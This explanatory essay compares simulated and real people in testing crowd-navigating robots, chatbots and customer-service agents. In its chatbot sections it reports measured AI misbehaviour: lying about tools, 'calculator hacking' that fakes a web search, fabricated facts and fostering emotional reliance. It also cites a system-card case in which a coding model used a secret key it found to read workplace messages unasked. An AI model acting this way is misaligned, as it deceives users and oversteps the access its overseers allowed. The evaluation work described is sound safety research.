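A robot can have a low collision rate but be useless because it stands still. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) addresses this "freezing robot problem". It describes how, once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* attributes robots' freezing in crowds partly to an explosion of uncertainty, in which the areas where people might soon be add up until they block every path. As a rough calculation, suppose people are scattered at random, averaging one per square metre, and the robot touches someone when their centres are 0.6 m apart. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will be, e^(−π × 0.6²), or 32 per cent, of positions are open to it. If it has to allow a further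 0.6 m for uncertainty about each person, only 1 per cent are open.

Even 32 per cent is about the level at which the open patches stop forming a route across a large crowd. This fits the argument that perfect prediction alone would not prevent freezing.

Trautman and colleagues tested whether it helps a robot moving among real people if its planner assumes they will cooperate. For about three months, they sent a small wheeled robot, the Pioneer 3-DX, on 6 m trips through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 of around 800 attempted runs. A planner that did not assume cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. A widely used type of reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by sight.

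These results cast doubt on benchmarks with invisible robots, because a robot that relies on people making room would probably do badly in one, yet it was the safer robot in the cafeteria. How much people cooperate may also depend on what the robot looks like. Trautman and colleagues found that diners hardly noticed the original version, especially in denser crowds, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a head with a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres for emergency stops, and the team thinks this probably influenced the crowd.

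Researchers can detect freezing in a simulator by counting the runs in which a robot fails to arrive in time. In Tan and colleagues' test, the controller that yields early ran out of time in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for the one that swerves late and 3 per cent for ORCA. It also had the most collisions with pedestrians, so its caution did not make it safer.

### The same policy in simulation and among people

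Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. After the Arena tests, they ran two of their policies and a conventional planner on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Each controlled the robot on 20 trips of 8 to 10 m, indoors and outdoors, past people acting out scripted encounters. A trip succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 m of a person. The replay-trained policy succeeded 19 times, the policy trained with Trajectron++ pedestrians 15 times, and the conventional planner 8 times.

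The two learned policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, but if they had been equally good, chance would still have produced a gap as large as 19 to 15 nearly one time in five. The conventional planner was clearly worse, but it treated people as stationary obstacles, so even crude simulated pedestrians would probably have exposed this weakness.

The 13.8 per cent of Arena runs with a pedestrian collision is not directly comparable with the single failure in 20 among people, because the robot's body, the length of the trip, the walkers and the definition of a failure all differed. One failure in 20 is also compatible with a true failure rate from 0.1 to 25 per cent. No study yet seems to have measured collision rates for the same policy doing the same task in simulation and among real people.

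Many of the other real-world trials are demonstrations. Shen and colleagues show a collision-free run through an exhibition venue and say that it does not establish statistical superiority. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes one run in a school corridor and one in a crowded lobby. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) gives rates per ten trials but counts a collision whenever the person has to yield to the robot. By that definition, an ORCA pedestrian who does half of the avoiding would produce a collision in almost every encounter. Its comparison also leaves out the crowd scenario because all the models did poorly in it.

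When a robot fails among real people, it is difficult to trace the failure to the simulated pedestrians. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) links such failures to human behaviour that the simulation left out, but also to noisy sensors and to people hidden from the robot's view. To separate these causes, a tester would have to record what the robot perceived as well as what the people did.

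### Why small trials can't count collisions

Measuring a robot's collision rate accurately takes thousands of trips, even when collisions are frequent. A tester needs about 2,300 trips with each robot to distinguish one that hits someone in 1 per cent of trips from one that does so in 2 per cent. At the pace of the cafeteria study, this would take more than two years, and both rates are far higher than anyone would accept on a pavement.

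Running such a trial to the end would mean letting a robot hit dozens of people. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues see the risk mainly in the early stages of development, when developers also most need the information. Having an operator who can stop the robot makes the trial acceptable but the collision count unreliable, because nobody can know whether the person would have stepped aside, and the number of interventions depends partly on how nervous the operator is.

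Scripted encounters are safer, but they remove much of what the trial should measure, because a participant who has agreed to walk past a robot expects it. Biswas and colleagues note that making people follow set paths can also cause them to behave unnaturally.

Near misses are more frequent than collisions, so a small trial can measure them. But converting them into a collision rate requires knowing how often people avoid a collision at the last moment, which is the human reaction in question. The conversion could also vary by place, for instance with the share of frail pedestrians.

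### Screening before trials with people

Developers of these simulators mostly make modest claims about them. Biswas and colleagues recommend using SocNavBench to choose algorithms and settings before a real-world evaluation, which they still consider necessary. *Crowd against the machine* (2021) also says that simulation cannot replace real tests, but points out that tests with real people involve so few participants that they "barely constitute a crowd". *Ratatouille* (2025) uses simulated ORCA pedestrians to test a policy trained on real-world data. The paper acknowledges that these pedestrians move differently from people, but defends the test as a practical way to compare many versions of a policy.

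This defence is convincing when one robot is much worse than the others. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of their robot, and the one with social force training came last with replayed, social force and Trajectron++ pedestrians, and again in Arena. It was not used in the trials with people, and a developer could reject it without exposing anyone to it.

The choice between ORCA and AIG-GST is harder, because it depends on how many people respond to the robot. Screening with only one attentive crowd would eliminate AIG-GST, perhaps wrongly. A more careful developer would vary the simulated pedestrians over the whole plausible range, which takes only more computing time, and discard a robot only if a rival does better across that range. If ORCA and AIG-GST were the only candidates, both would go on to trials with people.

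## Testing a model on recorded conversations

Chatbot developers can also test a new model on recorded conversations. They take a real conversation with an older model, keep everything up to and including one of the user's messages (the conversation prefix), and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, usually another language model, then checks the reply for faults such as invented facts or disallowed content. The test ends before the user would react to the new reply, whereas replayed pedestrians keep walking whatever the robot does.

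In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts made this way with what the models did after release. The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The candidate model then replies in an environment that imitates ChatGPT. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the team uses a fixed grading prompt for each known kind to measure how often it occurs. After release, the team applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model.

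In symbols, the forecast and the rate it is meant to predict are

forecast = Σ D_old(h) × m(h)

actual rate = Σ D_new(h) × m(h)

where h is a prefix and m(h) is the probability that the new model misbehaves in its next reply to it. D_old and D_new are how often that prefix comes up in conversations with the old model and with the new one. The new model itself supplies m(h), so if the test environment is perfect, the only thing wrong with the forecast is that it uses old prefixes. For opening messages, this matters only if people start bringing different requests. Later in a conversation, it also matters that the users were answering a different model.

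### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

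The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes that had favoured its own method, both in the figures for the rival forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates over 60 combinations of category and release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist between releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87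 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The team's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, by a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The average depended mostly on three categories. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, so its average was worse mainly because of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

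| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best evidence for the method is its forecast for lying about tools, which predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and it predicted a sharp fall when the rate actually tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

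They also point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It beat the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has only the simulation's forecast and doesn't know which rates will change. In eight categories, that forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction and three moved the opposite way.

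The method looks stronger when compared with the tests that OpenAI already used. These "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them, and they cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across the three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were in extremism, where the failure rate on those prompts stayed at 0.0 per cent and so predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

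Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4. The other 9 are retrospective, and the preregistered hypotheses did not include the comparison of directions. Still, the simulation should predict directions better than rates, because Williams and colleagues predict a direction by comparing the simulated rates for one model and the next, so an error that raises or lowers both rates cancels out.

The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. It found no new kinds in the real GPT-5.4 conversations. If the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out any new kind occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The evidence that it can do so is one retrospective case, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in simulated conversations before that model's release.

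### The environment and the old prefixes

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error with a further simulation. Besides running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, they ran it on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. This splits the error of each forecast into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)

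The first factor isolates the effect of outdated prefixes, because the model and the test environment are the same on both sides of the comparison. The second isolates the effect of the environment, because GPT-5.4 is replying to the kind of messages it actually received. The two effects can act in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues generated the test replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they suspect this mismatch, which they have since fixed, was the main cause. Tools remain a harder problem because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

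The prefix factor is more informative about people, because the newer prefixes include users' real replies to GPT-5.4. Using messages written to GPT-5.2 instead changed the rate of misbehaviour per reply by no more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. This is indirect evidence that users' reactions to the new model had a limited effect on that rate. But the two models were successive versions of the same product, so users had little reason to behave very differently. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

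Part of the prefix error may simply be due to the passing of time. Rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those periods make the comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues used prefixes from a longer period, but suggest taking them from the most recent conversations.

In principle, a tester could correct for old prefixes without simulating any users. Tennenholtz and colleagues connect conversation tests with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision rule would perform using data collected under another. The standard correction weights each recorded conversation by the probability that the new model would have written the old model's replies, divided by the probability that the old model would have written them. The probabilities of the users' messages cancel because users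 respond by the same rule in both cases.

The weights quickly become useless as conversations get longer. Suppose the old model was equally likely to ask a question or give an answer at every turn, and the new one asks a question nine times in ten. After five turns, a conversation in which the old model only asked questions has a weight of 1.8⁵, or about 19, and one in which it only gave answers has a weight near zero. A million recorded conversations carry as much information as about 84,000 equally weighted ones after five turns, and about 7,000 after ten. Real replies can differ in far more than two ways. Williams and colleagues instead weight all sampled prefixes equally, which works as long as the old and new models lead users into similar conversations.

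### Public conversations and coding agents

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write a new final reply to each of 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

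Sheahan and Carroll extended this to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They found that 95 per cent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to show whether a fault has doubled. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as they were elsewhere. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

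Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Such close agreement is odd, because WildChat's conversations are everyday chats and Petri's are deliberately provocative. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that extends to serious cases, or that ordinary faults such as inventing facts may drive Petri's overall scores too. They can't tell which explanation is right. The judge was an OpenAI model. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

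A coding agent needs responses from its environment during a test, even if the user doesn't reply. A single turn can involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files or running programs, and letting an unreleased model carry them out on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and examples of past tool responses.

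OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this set-up to compare two models on the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

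In one flagged case, GPT-6 Astra found a secret access key inside a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking permission. If it had asked, the test would have ended with that harmless question, without showing what the model would do after a refusal or after approval given without much thought.

### When the user's messages are frozen

Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in preliminary experiments. This did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they give no figures. Users' reactions may have little effect on the rates the researchers measured, or errors in the simulated reactions may have cancelled out the benefit. Extra turns also couldn't have fixed the largest errors, which came from the environment.

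Other tests depend much more on how a conversation develops. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 490 conversations in which the user's requirements grow, change or conflict. In one, a beginner asks for a spreadsheet to track stock, then for barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and finally for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, the model has to recognise that this has become a large software project and reject the schedule.

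The benchmark normally uses a reactive simulated user. A language model reads the tested model's reply and records, for example, whether it asks a question or breaks one of the user's constraints. Fixed rules then determine what the user does next, and a language model puts it into words. Chen and colleagues compared this user with three cheaper alternatives on the same 200 test cases.

| How the conversation reaches its final request | Pass rate |
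|---|---|
| The whole history is recorded, and the model writes only the last reply | 32.5% |
| The user's messages are recorded, and the model writes all of its own replies | 35.0% |
| A simulated user reacts to each reply | 36.5% |
| Fixed templates reveal the information in a set order | 43.5% |

The template version is easier because it states every requirement plainly. The other three differ by at most four percentage points, or eight of 200 cases. From these averages alone, a tester might conclude that recordings are nearly as good as a reactive user.

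The verdicts on individual cases were much less stable. Chen and colleagues took pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own reactive conversation. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation, it passed 45.8 per cent of the time, rising to 62.5 per cent when they gave it the entire history, including the successful model's replies. Models that had passed failed 54.2 per cent of the time with the user messages from the failed conversation and 60.4 per cent with its entire history. When models reused a conversation of their own, the verdict changed in only 3.6 per cent of cases with recorded user messages and never with a complete history.

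Chen and colleagues conclude that a recorded conversation carries the influence of the model that took part in it. The size of that influence is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 pairs in each direction, which would give each figure a margin of about 14 points either way. The study also lacks a control for ordinary variation between conversations. Reusing a model's own conversation shows that its final reply is stable when the history stays the same, but a fresh conversation with the same model might also have ended differently, so some of the changed verdicts could come from that variation. The reactive user is also simulated, so 36.5 per cent is not the pass rate with real people.

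The averages could stay stable while the verdicts changed because borrowed conversations helped some models and hurt others. This balance depends on taking the earlier replies from a mixture of models. If one model wrote them all, every tested model inherits the same strengths and mistakes. *TurnWise* (2026), another benchmark of longer conversations, used a weaker model's replies in one such test and reports that the scores changed but the ranking of the tested models usually did not.

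OpenAI's forecasts also rely on prefixes from a single older model, yet the measured prefix error was modest. The difference is probably due to what the graders look for. A model can invent a fact or write something hateful in almost any reply, whereas the result of the spreadsheet scenario depends on whether the model has already agreed to five expansions of the project. Chen and colleagues found that many failures disappeared when they put all the information into a single message, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the conversation unfolded.

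Experimenters sometimes want the user's messages to stay fixed. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's earlier replies harm its later ones. An earlier reply can affect later ones directly, because the model rereads it as part of the conversation, or indirectly, by changing what the user says next. Replaying the same user messages removes the indirect effect and leaves the direct one.

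In one experiment, researchers took completed conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged.", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, larger gains and losses partly cancelled out in the average. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It helped considerably on tasks that required calling the right software functions but hurt on programming tasks, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work.

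Li and colleagues next replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the score. This figure probably overstates the effect of editing, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and rewriting a reply can change the result even without an edit. A stricter comparison used 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and compared the edited versions with unedited ones that the model had also continued afresh. Editing still raised the score by 0.085 on average. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and the rest made no difference.

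Li and colleagues state that these effects don't include any later adaptation by the user. A real person who had just explained a problem at length and received only "Acknowledged." would probably complain, ask again or leave, but the replayed user carries on as if the original answer were still there. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, but we shouldn't expect a chatbot to improve by the same amount if it gave such replies to real customers.

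A tester can also start from a recorded conversation and have a simulated user continue it. DIVERT, the method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), reuses the early part of a conversation, such as greetings and identity checks, and starts several different continuations from points where the agent's decisions matter. This saves computing, so the tester can explore more outcomes with the same amount of it. After each branching point, though, the result again depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

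### Claims that recordings can support

Recorded conversations are a sound basis for claims about a single reply, as long as the new model's users resemble those in the recordings. A developer can use them to check whether the next version of a chatbot invents tool results more often than the current one, and to predict roughly how often it will do so. Based on the evidence from GPT-5.4, the predicted rate needs a wide margin of error, particularly when tools are involved. Comparing two models on the same prefixes is more reliable because many of the errors cancel.

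Rare failures need a different kind of test. OpenAI estimates that its experiments cannot reliably detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A test of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Even an accurate rate per reply doesn't give the rate per conversation, because users decide how long a conversation lasts. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 replies. If these faults occur independently, at least one appears in about 1.2 per cent of conversations with five replies and 2.4 per cent of those with ten. A model engaging enough to make users talk for longer could therefore expose more of them to the fault, even if its rate per reply stayed the same.

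The harm from a bad reply also depends on what the person does next. If a chatbot's regenerated reply falsely claims to have cancelled a booking, a grader can count the false claim. But the recording doesn't contain the customer's response to that reply, so the tester can't tell whether the customer would ask for a confirmation number or not find out until the bill arrives. To find out, the tester needs a real or simulated person to write the next message.

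## Running the same tasks with people and with simulated users

A simulated user can write the message that a recorded conversation lacks, but the resulting score is only useful if real users would have produced a similar one. The most direct check is to give people and simulated users the same tasks, with the same agent and scoring. Two 2026 studies, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* by Zhou and colleagues and *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri and colleagues, do this using τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents.

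### How τ-bench works

*τ-Bench* simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard is clicky, full-size and backlit, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, and must ask the customer for anything else it needs to know.

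At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in. The agent passes only if the two match exactly and its messages contained all the information the customer was supposed to get. This check is easy to run and needs no judge, but it doesn't account for who caused a mistake. If the customer forgets to mention the condition about the keyboard and the agent exchanges both items as asked, the agent fails.

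The simulated customer's instructions are to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and end the conversation once the goal is met. Chen, who compared simulated customers with real purchase decisions, points out that a customer following these instructions cannot decide against the goal.

The company Sierra has since released τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer also has to take steps, such as changing phone settings. In Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, agents' success rates fell by up to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a customer through these steps instead of doing everything themselves. Errors in how the simulated customer behaves can therefore affect the results a good deal.

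### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Three separate groups each played the customers in all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent passed 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. Its pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that played the user, reaching up to 77.8 per cent. The human figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a gap of 14 points is too large to be luck, although the 77.8 per cent is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 31 results.

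The simulated customers also wrote differently. For each measured habit, Zhou and colleagues calculate a similarity score

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulated customers' rate and H is the people's rate. The table applies this formula to some of the published rates for GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
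| Fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Change approach or propose an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

People also used accusing language more often than any of the simulated customers. The difference in disclosure is clearest in a task about returning an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when the agent asked again. GPT-4o answered all three requests in full sentences, saying that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

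Four of the 31 models were specialised, meaning trained to imitate people. The agent did worse with all four than with real people. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes confused the roles and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low pass rates to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism, and cite their low scores for resembling people. This explanation fits CoSER-8B less well than the other three, because its resemblance score is middling.

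### One index for six kinds of resemblance

The resemblance score is the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 are average similarity scores for communication style, the way customers give information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Eval measures how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings. The calibration error compares pass rates. Zhou and colleagues group the tasks by difficulty and calculate

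calibration error = Σ w × |pass rate with simulated users − pass rate with people|

where w is each group's share of the tasks. An error of 0.10 means that the two pass rates differ by 10 percentage points in the average group.

The highest-scoring simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The three groups of people scored about 93 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other. Most of the 16.7-point difference between DeepSeek and people has little to do with pass rates. Communication style accounts for 7.1 points and calibration for only 0.6. One measure of style is how often a customer uses a dash, counted as a sign of formal writing.

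A tester who wants an accurate pass rate should therefore look at the calibration error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, yet its index of 60.3 is the fourth lowest of the 31. Groups of people differ from each other by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because the measure counts only their size. The median simulated customer has an error of 0.123, so much of the measured error is noise. These are revised figures, and some changed a great deal between versions of the paper, with GPT-4o-mini's error falling from 0.382 to 0.123.

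The calibration error is also an upper limit on how much a simulated customer can shift the overall pass rate, because an average of absolute gaps is never smaller than the gap between the averages. For at least half of the 31 models, the overall pass rate with simulated customers was therefore within about 12 points of the rate with people, and the 14-point gap is an extreme case.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, separate resemblance from calibration more thoroughly. They reused 483 of the human conversations to compare several methods of making simulated users more lifelike, including one of their own. The methods that best resembled people were not consistently the best at reproducing how often and how the agent failed. The index also gives the same similarity score to a simulated customer who hedges twice as often as people and one who hedges half as often,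 so the score doesn't show whether a habit is too frequent or too rare.

Some faults may not show up in any such measure. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of tests for simulated users detected the bias.

### Why the agent did better with simulated customers

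*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes agents' higher pass rates with simulated customers to an "easy mode" in which the customers volunteer information, stay patient and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake. The matched conversations show that these habits occur together with higher pass rates, but not which of them, if any, causes the difference.

Some evidence suggests that users' temperament affects how well agents perform. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* altered the traits of simulated customers on τ-bench tasks, and the performance of leading models fell by 4 to 20 per cent on average. This shows that agents are sensitive to impatience, but the impatience was simulated, so the study doesn't show how much of it agents would meet among real customers.

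Early disclosure, however, doesn't look like a main cause of inflated scores. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), seven language models played the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Another model checked whether each simulated customer had followed its instructions. The most common breach, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent asked for it. Pass rates in those conversations were 4.3 points lower on average, though the direction of the difference varied between customers and types of business. Early disclosure might be more common in hard tasks, which would hide a benefit.

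The effect was much larger when the simulated customer strayed from its goal, for instance by accepting an outcome that its instructions ruled out. In the 134 conversations where this happened, the pass rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower than in comparable ones. A person playing a customer can make the same kind of mistake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users, and the agent alone for 24.5 and 48.9 per cent respectively.

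Some of these user errors would also happen in a real shop, where people misread questions and give the wrong order number, but others probably come from the role-play. A participant can overlook the condition about the backlit keyboard in the instructions, whereas a real customer would know what they wanted. When asked to identify the air purifier order, the role-player could only say "I am not sure", but someone who had bought it could look for the confirmation email. Errors caused by the role-play may make the human pass rate lower than it would be with real customers.

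Other features of the study raise it. Participants lost no money if a pretend refund went wrong, so real customers may be angrier and more persistent than they were. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the human sessions and kept only those it passed. One criterion was whether participants had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. This removes careless work, but it may also remove people who behaved like customers who lose interest or give up.

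The finding that holds up is that an agent often passes more tasks when a general-purpose language model plays the customer than when people do. We don't know how much of that gap would remain with real customers, or even whether it would run in the same direction.

### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed the task. They were about as likely to report success when the conversation had failed the automatic check as when it had passed. They called 70.6 per cent of the failed conversations successful, and 33 per cent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

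Either the check or the participant can be right. The check can fail an agent that solved the problem in a different but acceptable way. If a participant misreads the instructions and the agent does exactly what they ask, the check also fails the agent, though the participant may well be satisfied. But someone who sees only the conversation may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item.

Refusals account for some of the disagreement in the other direction. The survey had a separate answer for agents that clearly explained that company policy prevented them from completing the task. In 81 per cent of the conversations where people chose that answer, the agent passed the automatic check. An agent that refuses a forbidden refund has done its job, even though the customer's problem isn't solved. For a safety test, the check is the better guide in these cases.

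The figures of 63.6 and 77.8 per cent can still be compared as database outcomes, because the same check scored both. The difference doesn't mean that another 14 per cent of customers would be satisfied.

Asking simulated customers for their opinion doesn't solve this problem either. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the participants' by 55 per cent of the rating scale for how human-like the agent seemed, and by 18 per cent for its overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. *GAUGE* (2026) tested deliberately weakened agents with simulated customers and measured how often apparent satisfaction coincided with a failed check. By one of the study's two measures, this rate was 66.7 per cent with GPT-5.4 as the customer and 43.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are far above the study's 20 per cent target for a valid measure. The two rates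 aren't directly comparable, because the two customers led the same agents into different conversations.

### Changing only the simulated customer

The automatic score varies with the model that plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found the nine-point difference by running all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four simulated customers. The agent, GPT-4o, passed an average of 67.0 per cent of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maximum difference is the same in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

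The exact size of that difference is uncertain, because there were only three runs each and the standard deviation was over three points. Jain and Sandhu's larger comparison confirms that the effect is real. GPT-5.5's average pass rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across their seven simulated customers, and from 58.8 to 88.6 per cent on the shop tasks alone. About half of the overall range is due to the customer played by GPT-5.4-mini, which was also the worst at following its instructions. Without it, the lowest average would have been 72.0 per cent.

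Scores on other benchmarks vary less with the choice of simulated user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which also tests agents that use software tools, GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across different simulated users. A manual review of 312 of the simulated user's replies found four errors. Different models may play the user more similarly when the user mostly answers specific questions from the agent.

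*HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much agents benefit from human participation. As the agent, GPT-4.1 benefited with all four simulated users, though by different amounts. A result that holds for several simulated users is more convincing than a precise figure from one, though the simulated users could all share the same error.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues' comparison with people covers fewer tasks but a wider range of users. They recruited groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most with about 40 people each. Each person played the customer in four shop tasks, drawn from a set of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent.

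To choose the 18 tasks, the team first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of passes, from zero to five, so the simulated pass rate over the whole set is 50 per cent. With participants in the United States, the pass rate was 45.2 per cent and the calibration error was 15.1 points, or 0.151 on the scale used above.

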